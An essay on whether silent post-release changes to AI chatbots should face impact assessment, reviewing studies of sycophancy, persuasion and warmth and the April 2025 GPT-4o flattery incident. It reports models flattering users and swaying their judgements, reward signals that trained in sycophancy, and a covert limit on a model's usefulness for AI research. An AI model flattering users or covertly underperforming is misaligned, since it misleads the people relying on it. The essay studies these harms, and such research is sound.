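# Should silent changes to a deployed AI model's behaviour be assessed before release?

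## What a silent change to a deployed model is

Companies that run AI chatbots keep changing them after release. They retrain the underlying model, rewrite its instructions, adjust the filters around it or send some requests to a different model, usually without renaming the product. Many of these changes are unannounced. People use chatbots for work, advice and company, so a change in how a model answers may change what its users think, feel or decide. It is an open question whether that influence is strong enough to justify legally requiring companies to study a change's likely effects on users before releasing it.

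A small case from September 2026 gives an idea of how such a change looks to a user. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same political questions to five chatbot set-ups, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, twice a day for 30 days through their ordinary chat pages. Vasilyev also asked Claude each day for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. It usually answered January 2026, but from 18 to 24 September, except on the 22nd, it answered August 2026. On those six days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated proposed government reforms as smaller in effect and less contested among experts. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, as Vasilyev grants, but the measurable differences in the writing on the same days suggest that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration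 under the same name. The shift was modest (scores for past presidential actions barely moved), and a user could have discovered it only by asking the model about itself.

### The layers of a deployed model

A deployed model seems like one thing to its users, but it has several parts, and the company can edit most of them separately. The most basic part is the weights, the numbers that training produces. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and the model learns nothing from its users until the developers train the next version. A new round of training takes weeks or months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in roughly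 its first year, all of which involved new training and were aimed at personality and helpfulness. Compression also changes the weights, and can do so without new training. A host stores the numbers at lower precision to save memory, which may change the model's answers slightly.

The system prompt is separate from the model's weights. It is ordinary text containing the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, point out that an operator can therefore edit it instantly, whereas retraining or new code takes time. They found that Anthropic's instructions went from letting Claude write violent or sexual fiction within limits to banning graphic material within a few months. Some companies have designed their software to make such edits easy. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System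 at LinkedIn* (2026) describes engineers releasing prompt changes as configuration, which changes the system's behaviour without changing its code.

Training, the system prompt, or both can set a model's persona, meaning the consistent manner and character it presents. The time it takes to change a persona depends on which of these sets it. OpenAI altered GPT-4o's character by retraining the model. The preset styles that many chatbots offer mostly work by adding instructions, so an operator could make such a persona warmer or colder in a minute.

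Safety filters are separate programs, often small models called classifiers, that inspect requests or answers and block some of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company received a report in the summer of 2026 of a way round the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) dates the redeployment to 1 July and records that the weights stayed the same. Training a new filter takes longer than adding a line to a prompt, but it can still be quick, as Fable 5 was redeployed after nineteen days offline.

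Routing determines which model answers a query. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing a model for users' queries, and some users complained about what Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* calls an invisible model picker. Routing can also be disclosed to users. If the filter on Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user gets a notice, according to 9to5Google. Once the second model is running, a developer can redirect traffic to it by changing a rule on a server.

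The last layer consists of default settings, each of which can be changed by editing a single value. Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how the system picks each next word from the model's probabilities, and the effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. According to an Anthropic report quoted by longform.social, the company lowered the default effort in its programming tool Claude Code from high to medium on 4 March 2026 to reduce delays, and reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

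Ease of editing is a poor guide to how much oversight a layer needs. *Layered Mutability* (2026), which deals with AI agents that modify themselves, proposes a score that rises when a layer changes often, strongly shapes behaviour, is hard to reverse and is hard to observe. Weights score high even though they seldom change. The scores are only illustrative and apply imperfectly to commercial chatbots. An operator can reverse a prompt edit in seconds, but the public usually cannot read the prompt, although it would be easy to monitor in principle.

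The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. In October 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had xAI's chatbot Grok 4 score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science repeatedly. On the website, the scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, with no documented change of version, they were between 70 and 75. Through the API, which software developers use to call the model, the average was 24.8 both times, so a researcher who tested only the API would have missed the change.

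### The definition

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the definition that best fits this range of cases. A silent update, or silent change, is any alteration to a system already in use that "materially affects" what users experience and that the company has not disclosed to the public. The change can be in any layer of the system, so an unannounced new filter counts even if the weights stay the same. A change that comes with public documentation, version information or a new evaluation does not count.

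To score companies, Abraham and Bucknall use a stricter wording, which requires the disclosure to tie the change to a named version and a date. A release note that mentions unspecified improvements might satisfy the looser wording but would fail the stricter one. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "materially". Read literally, it would no longer count a change as silent if the company had evaluated it but kept the evaluation to itself.

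A company can also disclose a change publicly without telling users. In July 2026 Microsoft switched on OpenAI's models by default for eligible business customers of its Copilot assistant. *The Silent Engine Swap*, a training page for office workers, observes that the notice was in documentation for administrators, who could opt out, and that neither company described any message to users. This was not a silent change under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, though it may have been effectively silent for many Copilot users.

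Careful customers try to protect themselves by requesting a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, instead of an alias, which is a name the provider can point to a different version. Facchini distinguishes "product drift", where the provider replaces the model behind a name, from "version drift", where the provider keeps the model but changes how it is served. A snapshot protects against product drift, at least until the provider retires it, but does much less against version drift. Anthropic tells developers that the weights behind a model's identifier are fixed, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Facchini also found that providers generally date replacements but not changes in serving, which makes changes in serving much harder to trace.

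### Undisclosed, unassessed and accidental changes

Complaints about changed models tend to run together three things that call for different remedies.

A company may choose not to announce what it has done to a model. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a policy that covertly limited the use of Claude Fable 5 for AI research, after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Fable 5 was new at the time, so this was perhaps more a hidden behaviour than a hidden change, but the same objection applies to both, and disclosure answers it.

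A company may also announce a change without any published study of how it affects the people who rely on the old version. Google stated in its changelog for 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini happened to be testing both models in an experiment where models decided how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. The advantage for graduates of elite universities was 0.41 standard deviations with the older model and 0.61 with the newer one. Facchini ran each model only once and reports the result as description only. Google may well have run its own tests, but customers who read the notice that day would have learned only that the model had changed, not that this bias might have grown by half.

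A company can also change a model's behaviour by accident. The best-known example is the overly flattering GPT-4o of April 2025, which came from a deliberate update with an unforeseen result. Accidents often happen this way, so a duty to assess deliberate changes could catch some of them. It would do little about faults that arise without a deliberate change, which companies need to monitor for after release.

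The three are hard to tell apart from outside. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave Vasilyev markedly more neutral scores and hedged about twice as often. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev does not know the cause. Researchers who use fixed snapshots have the same problem. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that one GPT-4o checkpoint answered "yes" to an identical moral question 30.3% of the time on 5 March and 14% on 14 March, with stable rates within each session. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that appeared in all eight runs on a dated GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 and in none of eight in June. It calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. That seems too strong, since a change in how OpenAI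 served the same weights could presumably also explain the difference.

Ordinary users have even less information. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes Claude customers spending weeks in April swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed and why.

### How a change reaches users

OpenAI's May 2025 account of its release procedure is a reasonable guide to how a large company releases a retrained model, even though the procedure had just failed to stop the release of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Staff first test the new version offline on fixed sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experts then talk to it and judge whether it feels right. Safety tests, aimed mostly at malicious users, can block the release.

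The company then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. These measures capture what users like in the short run, which may differ from what is good for them. The people in the test are already using the changed model, so an assessment that begins after the test does not happen "before release" for them.

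If the results look good, the company may use a staged rollout, releasing the new version to a growing share of users so that faults show before everyone is affected. During the rollout, two customers can ask the same chatbot the same question and reach different systems. The French company Mistral moved its users to a redesigned service in phases from 14 September 2026, and Vasilyev's account switched on 27 September. The comments became three to four times longer, and the model's stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. The main on-screen sign that day was that "incognito" mode had become "Temporary chat". A staged rollout can also be very short. OpenAI's in April 2025 took two days.

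When something goes wrong, the company can roll the service back to its previous version. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours, so the company first edited the system prompt as a stopgap. A rollback repairs the service only from that point on. It doesn't undo the conversations people have already had or what they did as a result.

All this describes retrained models. Much less is public about how developers check edits to the system prompt, which is one of the quickest layers to change. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts and appear to write and revise them ad hoc. As far as outsiders can tell, prompts are among the least examined layers.

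### Four possible duties

The law could ask four things of a company that changes a model, each heavier than the one before.

The lightest measure is to tell users. Companies now largely decide for themselves how to do this. Facchini read the documentation of five model providers and one hosting company and found that the stated notice before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. Stated notice could be compared with practice for two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and both had promised six months but gave three. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model.

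A company could also be required to record each change, whether or not it publishes the record. Neumann and colleagues want a log for system prompts that covers what changed, when, why and by whom, along with the expected effects, the approvals and a plan for reversing the change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), on AI in credit decisions, gives a similar list from financial risk management: a cause, a test, an approver and a rollback path. It adds that weight updates fit such a log badly because they do not break down into separate, named changes.

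A duty to assess the change before release is more demanding still. An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a change could harm, how likely that is and what will limit the harm. Neumann and colleagues propose one whenever a new system prompt substantially alters behaviour, and say it should identify the groups most affected, the trade-offs and the follow-up monitoring. Offline tests overlap with this but are narrower. They measure whether the new version performs well, so a model can pass them all and still unsettle people who had come to depend on the old one.

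The heaviest duty is to obtain approval from an outside body, as makers of some medical devices must.

The dispute over silent changes is mainly about assessment, but the other three duties keep coming up. If telling users were enough to protect them, there would be no need to require an assessment. Without a record, there is no agreed account of the model's earlier behaviour to compare with its new behaviour. A regulator that doubts a company's assessment of its own product will want a say in the outcome.

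Much also depends on which changes trigger which duties. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three triggers and call their thresholds illustrative. Altering a component such as the system prompt or the routing would require a logged disclosure, and a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. Only a marked shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. Under that scheme, a company could make its chatbot much warmer or colder and only have to disclose the change in a log and update its documentation. Whether that is too little depends on how much a model's manner affects the people who talk to it.

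## Experiments on how a model's manner affects its users

The case for assessing changes in manner before release starts from a claim about people. When a company makes a chatbot warmer, colder or more agreeable, the argument goes, it intervenes in the thinking of everyone who uses it. The argument has four premises:

1. A model's manner affects what its users believe, feel or choose.
2. The provider controls that manner.
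3. Users cannot see the change or refuse it.
4. With enough users, even small effects matter.

The second premise needs little argument, since providers train the models and write the system prompts. The third is less certain than it seems, because someone who never heard about a change may still notice that a chatbot has started to flatter. The fourth is partly arithmetic and partly a judgement about which kinds of influence a company should have to justify. Experiments can test the first premise most directly, and researchers have now done so several times.

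An ideal test would take people who already use a chatbot, change its manner for a random half of them without telling them, and follow everyone for months. None of the experiments below does this. They also cover two aspects of manner, the model's tone and how readily it takes the user's side, which have different effects on users.

### Sycophancy in personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In each of the first two, about 800 people imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or sided with the forum. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.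 In the third experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a real quarrel of their own.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one, and half a point (10%) less willing to repair the relationship. The imagined dilemmas produced larger differences, of up to two points on being in the right and one and a half on willingness to repair. These are stated intentions, but Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Participants also said they were about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions, which is a weaker finding than the word "dependence" in the paper's title suggests.

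Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the reply, making it either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and found no significant effect on either rating. When told that the reply came from an AI rather than a person, participants trusted the source less, but the reply swayed them just as much.

The size of the main effect is harder to apply to an update. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment was realistic, since it approved of users about as often as leading commercial systems do, but the critical chatbot was unusual. The experiment had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. It therefore shows roughly what happens when an ordinary chatbot becomes critical, or the reverse, and most updates presumably change a model much less than that.

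### Opinions and decisions

Sycophancy also affects political opinions, at least over a few minutes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their design. In the first, 1,083 Americans chatted with GPT-4o. The researchers told one group's chatbot to validate the participant's view of gun control and another's to question it. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, repeated this with GPT-5 on abortion, immigration and healthcare.

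Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the roles of facts and validation in sycophancy separately. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the null result for tone in the quarrel experiments, since in both cases the model's pleasantness mattered less than the content of its replies.

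*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the work as finding that the standard models, which are the ones people would actually have used, had no effect on political attitudes, and that the specially instructed models shifted them only sometimes.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most serious challenge to the idea that sycophancy pushes people to extremes. In March 2026 they had 1,510 Americans make ten decisions each from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger or how far to revise a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after about three minutes with a chatbot whose system prompt imitated consumer products, or after the same time with a chatbot that differed only in an added prompt instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

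The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when they decided alone, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

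For a company updating a chatbot, however, the relevant comparison is between the old version and the new one, not with people who decide alone, because its users already have a chatbot. The system prompt that made the chatbot more sycophantic led it to bring people together significantly less than the ordinary version did, although it did not push them further apart than they would have been without any chat.

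Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn roughly how much chatbots flatter and discount the advice accordingly, so sycophancy distorts choices only when it exceeds what people are used to. If they are right, a silent increase in sycophancy would be bad for users, because they would keep applying the discount they learned from the old version. The experiment did not test this directly, and participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style. But the advice did less to bring together people who used AI less than weekly, who had probably had less practice at discounting.

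A real update would probably have a smaller effect, because the experimental prompt made the model much more sycophantic than the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked. But the decisions were mostly short exercises with a few dollars at stake, and people may discount flattery less well when they are asking about a marriage or an illness. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that when people had to discover a hidden rule, even a default chatbot raised their confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

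The studies also seem to disagree about whether users want sycophancy. Participants in the quarrel experiments rated the sycophantic model more highly and trusted it more, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The results probably differ because the quarrel experiments compared the sycophantic model with a disapproving one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared theirs with one that was already flattering. People may like about as much agreement as they now get, which would give companies little reason to increase or reduce it.

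### Persuasiveness

The largest experiments measured how training and prompting change a model's persuasiveness. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale, and then a model instructed to persuade them argued for a position. Further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

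The 27% came from changing the strategy in the prompt. In the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling it to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some prompts that drew on psychology, such as one to reframe an issue in moral terms, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

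Of the studies here, the same preprint comes closest to testing a real update. It compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size and different only in OpenAI's later training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than the gain the researchers would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, which is a reason to measure such effects instead of inferring them from an update's purpose.

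Still, both versions were following an instruction to persuade, and most people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a summary never use one with that instruction. The difference between the versions is therefore much better evidence of what the update made possible than of how it affected ordinary users.

Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with participants from one of the experiments a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. So a single conversation can have a lasting effect on someone's opinion, at least when it is meant to persuade.

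### Warmth

A friendlier tone alone did not change how people judged their quarrels, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) give a reason to doubt that a company can safely make its chatbot friendlier. Their experiment, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested models and involved no users. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 real chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models on the results. They then asked the original and the warm models factual and medical questions with known answers.

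The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11.9 points higher when the user's message expressed sadness. To test for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to match the user, Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question with and without a mistaken belief attached ("I think the answer is..."). When the belief was included, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

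Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any retraining would have made the models less accurate. They trained three of the models on colder rewrites of the same conversations, and those models stayed about as accurate as before or improved. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also reduced accuracy, but the loss was smaller and less consistent. Training for warmth hardly changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model's knowledge score. A company that checked a friendlier model only on tests like these could miss the loss of accuracy.

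Taken with the quarrel experiments, this suggests that a model's tone could affect users indirectly. Warmth may have little effect by itself, but training a model to be warm can make it agree with users more, and agreement does affect them. None of these studies tested the whole sequence, from warmer training to a change in users. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that commercial training is more elaborate than theirs and may avoid the trade-off.

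### Loneliness and dependence

The main evidence on users' feelings over a longer period is a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to type to the default version of GPT-4o or speak to a voice version, which a system prompt made either professional or emotionally engaging. They also assigned people to talk about personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

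The effects were small and mixed. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The largest of these differences was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the advantages faded with heavier use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less dependent.

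The comparison between the two voices is the most like an update, because only the system prompt changed. People used the engaging voice slightly longer than the neutral one, at 6.2 minutes a day against 5.6, but the estimated effects on loneliness were almost the same. This is weak evidence that changing a chatbot's expressiveness through its prompt has little effect on loneliness when people use it lightly for a month.

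The trial's most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so this may show that lonely people talk to chatbots more. Adjusting the comparison of voices for time spent also partly undoes the randomisation, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness could have been seasonal.

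### How close the experiments come to an update

The studies differ in whether the researchers changed only the model's manner and in how long afterwards they looked for an effect, and both differences matter for judging updates.

| Study | What differed between groups | Manner alone? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Approval or disapproval of the user's conduct; separately, tone | Only for tone, which had no effect on judgements | Straight after the reply or chat |
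| Rathje and colleagues | Instructions to validate or challenge | Only where the chatbot gave no facts | Straight after the chat |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | One addition to the system prompt | Close, though the arguments changed too | Straight after the chat |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Training, prompt and model | No, all models tried to persuade | One month, in one experiment |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; topic; expressiveness | Between the two voices | After four weeks of use |
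| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warm or cold training | Intended, but accuracy changed as well | No users |

The first premise holds on this evidence, with limits. Making a model side with its users more, or choose its facts more selectively, can change what people think and intend to do within minutes. Changing only its tone has shown little effect on their judgements. There is little evidence on lasting effects. Some of the effect of persuasion can last a month, while a month of contact with a more expressive voice had little effect. It is not known whether the effects of repeated mild sycophancy add up over a year.

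These experiments also did not test how people react to losing a manner they have grown attached to, and this gap matters more for silent changes. In all of them, participants either met a manner that was new to them or expected to meet different ones. Users have described something like grief after losing a familiar persona, which a comparison between groups of newcomers would not detect.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that regulators could require audits of a model's behaviour before deployment. They gave 11 commercial and open models thousands of requests for advice and accounts of bad conduct, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. As part of an audit, a company could run the same test on the old and new versions of a chatbot without exposing users to the new one. The results would show whether the new version was more sycophantic,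 but not how users would respond to it.

### Whether users can see the change

People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people rate chatbots and found a very large difference (2.32 standard deviations) between the more and less sycophantic ones. In ordinary use, people seem to mistake sycophancy for impartiality. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Participants in the quarrel experiments often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair".

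Some users eventually notice a model's sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of posts about ChatGPT, describes people who no longer knew which answers to believe once they saw that it would validate any position. Others valued the validation, and some used it as an accessible form of therapy. The posts come from people who noticed something, so they can't be used to estimate how many users didn't.

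Users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic are probably still not fully protected from its effects. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulated users to study how a chatbot and a person can reinforce a false belief until the person is almost certain of it. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic fell into these spirals much less often than naive ones, but sycophancy still made the spirals more common among them. When the chatbot flattered too much, the informed users quickly noticed and stopped trusting it. A moderate increase in sycophancy could therefore do more harm than a blatant one, and anyone who relies on user complaints to reveal bad updates might miss it.

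This weakens the case that disclosure is enough. A notice that a chatbot has become more agreeable could help people give its agreement less weight, but those who take agreement for objectivity may not see why the notice concerns them. Users of a consumer chatbot who don't want the change can usually avoid it only by leaving or by writing instructions to counteract it.

### Scale, and the objection that every edit influences people

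Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at a billion in 2026. If a change led one user in ten thousand to make a seriously worse decision, it would affect 100,000 people, and a trial with a thousand participants would almost certainly miss the effect. Rare benefits would add up in the same way, and the ordinary chatbot in their experiment did improve people's answers. The number of users is therefore a reason to find out what a change does, but it doesn't show that the change is harmful.

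It is also open to the objection that every product edit influences people. A news site that moves a headline or a shop that rewords a button changes what its visitors do, and nobody asks it for an impact assessment. If influencing a large audience were enough to require an assessment, nearly every product edit would need one.

Facebook faced a similar dispute after Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that the company had reduced the number of emotional posts in some users' feeds for a week in January 2012. The experiment involved 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, and those who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that the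 result was still important because, at Facebook's scale, even smaller effects would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

Many people were angry that Facebook had tried to alter users' moods with no consent beyond its general terms. The journal published an editorial expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules on human research. Defenders replied that Facebook's software already chose which posts everyone saw, and that the company constantly changed how it chose them. They argued that critics were objecting to the one time the company had checked how it was affecting people, and that the experiment had at least produced public knowledge about the effect.

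The chatbot experiments help show where each side had a point. The Facebook result shows that a real effect can be too small to justify much procedure, however large the audience. The study also measured words, which are a rough guide to feelings. A chatbot's influence differs in kind from a feed's, because people bring a chatbot specific decisions and act on its answers. Some of the effects measured with chatbots are also far larger, although they come from sharper contrasts than most updates would produce.

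A workable duty to assess changes would therefore need a narrower trigger than influence on users. The experiments suggest looking for changes in how often a model approves of users' conduct, whether it presents only one side of the facts, and whether it corrects mistaken beliefs. A company can measure each of these in the old and new versions. The stated purpose of a change would be a poor trigger, because warmth training meant to affect only style also affected accuracy.

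### Why rules should not single out tests

The Facebook dispute raises a practical problem for any such duty, because the public may judge a test more harshly than an untested change. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which reports 16 experiments with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps when they insert a catheter, and could print the steps on the doctors' badges or on posters in the treatment rooms. Participants mostly accepted either policy for all patients, but they objected more when the director assigned patients at random to one or the other to learn which saved more lives.

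The pattern appeared in several fields and among professionals as well as the public. One possible reason is that running an experiment shows that the person in charge doesn't know what works, whereas someone who imposes a policy appears to know. Other researchers dispute how general the aversion is. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020), in *Critical Condition*, found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst condition within them. If so, people who object to a test of a manipulative chatbot may mainly be objecting to the manipulation.

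Even so, lawmakers could easily write the aversion into law. Suppose a statute required consent and outside review whenever a company ran an A/B test on users' emotions or opinions, but nothing when it released the same change to everyone. The easiest way to comply would be to skip the test. More people would then get the new version, and the company would have no comparison group for measuring its effect on them.

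To avoid this, the duty to assess has to apply to the change itself, whether or not the company tests it. A small trial with monitoring and a rule for stopping early could then count towards the assessment. Even a small trial exposes some users to the change, so the company would first have to run checks that involve no users, such as counting how often the model sides with someone who is clearly in the wrong.

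## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it tested the update without users and then in a small trial with them. The update passed, but once released it made the model flatter ChatGPT's users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published an unusually frank account of its mistakes, which makes this the best-documented case of an assessment failing to catch a problem.

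### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It made no proactive announcement because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later admitted that its release notes had contained too little about what was different.

Staff spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt to curb the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The prompt edit was unlikely to be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for a later model, notes that a system prompt affects a model's output less than training does.

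The faulty version was therefore in use for four or five days in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. OpenAI did not say how many of those users had talked to the faulty version.

Whether this was a silent change is debatable, because people could learn that GPT-4o had changed, but OpenAI had told them little about how. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but conceded that it "glazes too much" (flatters).

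OpenAI had also said little about an earlier update. Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that the company had announced a March update to GPT-4o in a single tweet, in which it promised better coding and fewer emojis. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had earlier explained that it lacked research methods for tracking and communicating subtle improvements at scale, and had called its updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort". If so, a duty to notify users would have helped little in April, because the company could not have told them about an effect it had not measured.

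### How training produced the flattery

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which are numerical ratings of qualities such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and these weights determine which answer scores higher overall when the signals favour different answers.

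The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

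An invented example shows how changes that look harmless individually can do this. Suppose someone asks about putting their savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can reply candidly or flatteringly. The candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores, with all the weight on quality at first. Two separate training changes then each move 20% of the weight to approval.

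| Invented training set-up | Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| Either change alone | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 | Candid |
| Both changes | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once approval has more than a third of the weight, even if quality still counts for more. A company that tested each change separately would find the candid reply ahead both times. It would have some warning if it also looked at the margin, which shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08.

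Real training involves many more signals, and OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted them or report an experiment that removed each change in turn. It said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company has not shown that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was the main cause.

OpenAI does evaluate the combined model after testing many of the adjustments separately, and the April update went through that evaluation. The mechanism is still a reason for any legal duty to cover the whole release, because a rule exempting changes that looked minor on their own would let a company reach the bottom row of the table without having to assess anything.

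### Why the review passed it

The results of the offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking more about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company was also researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users or encourage emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of the release process.

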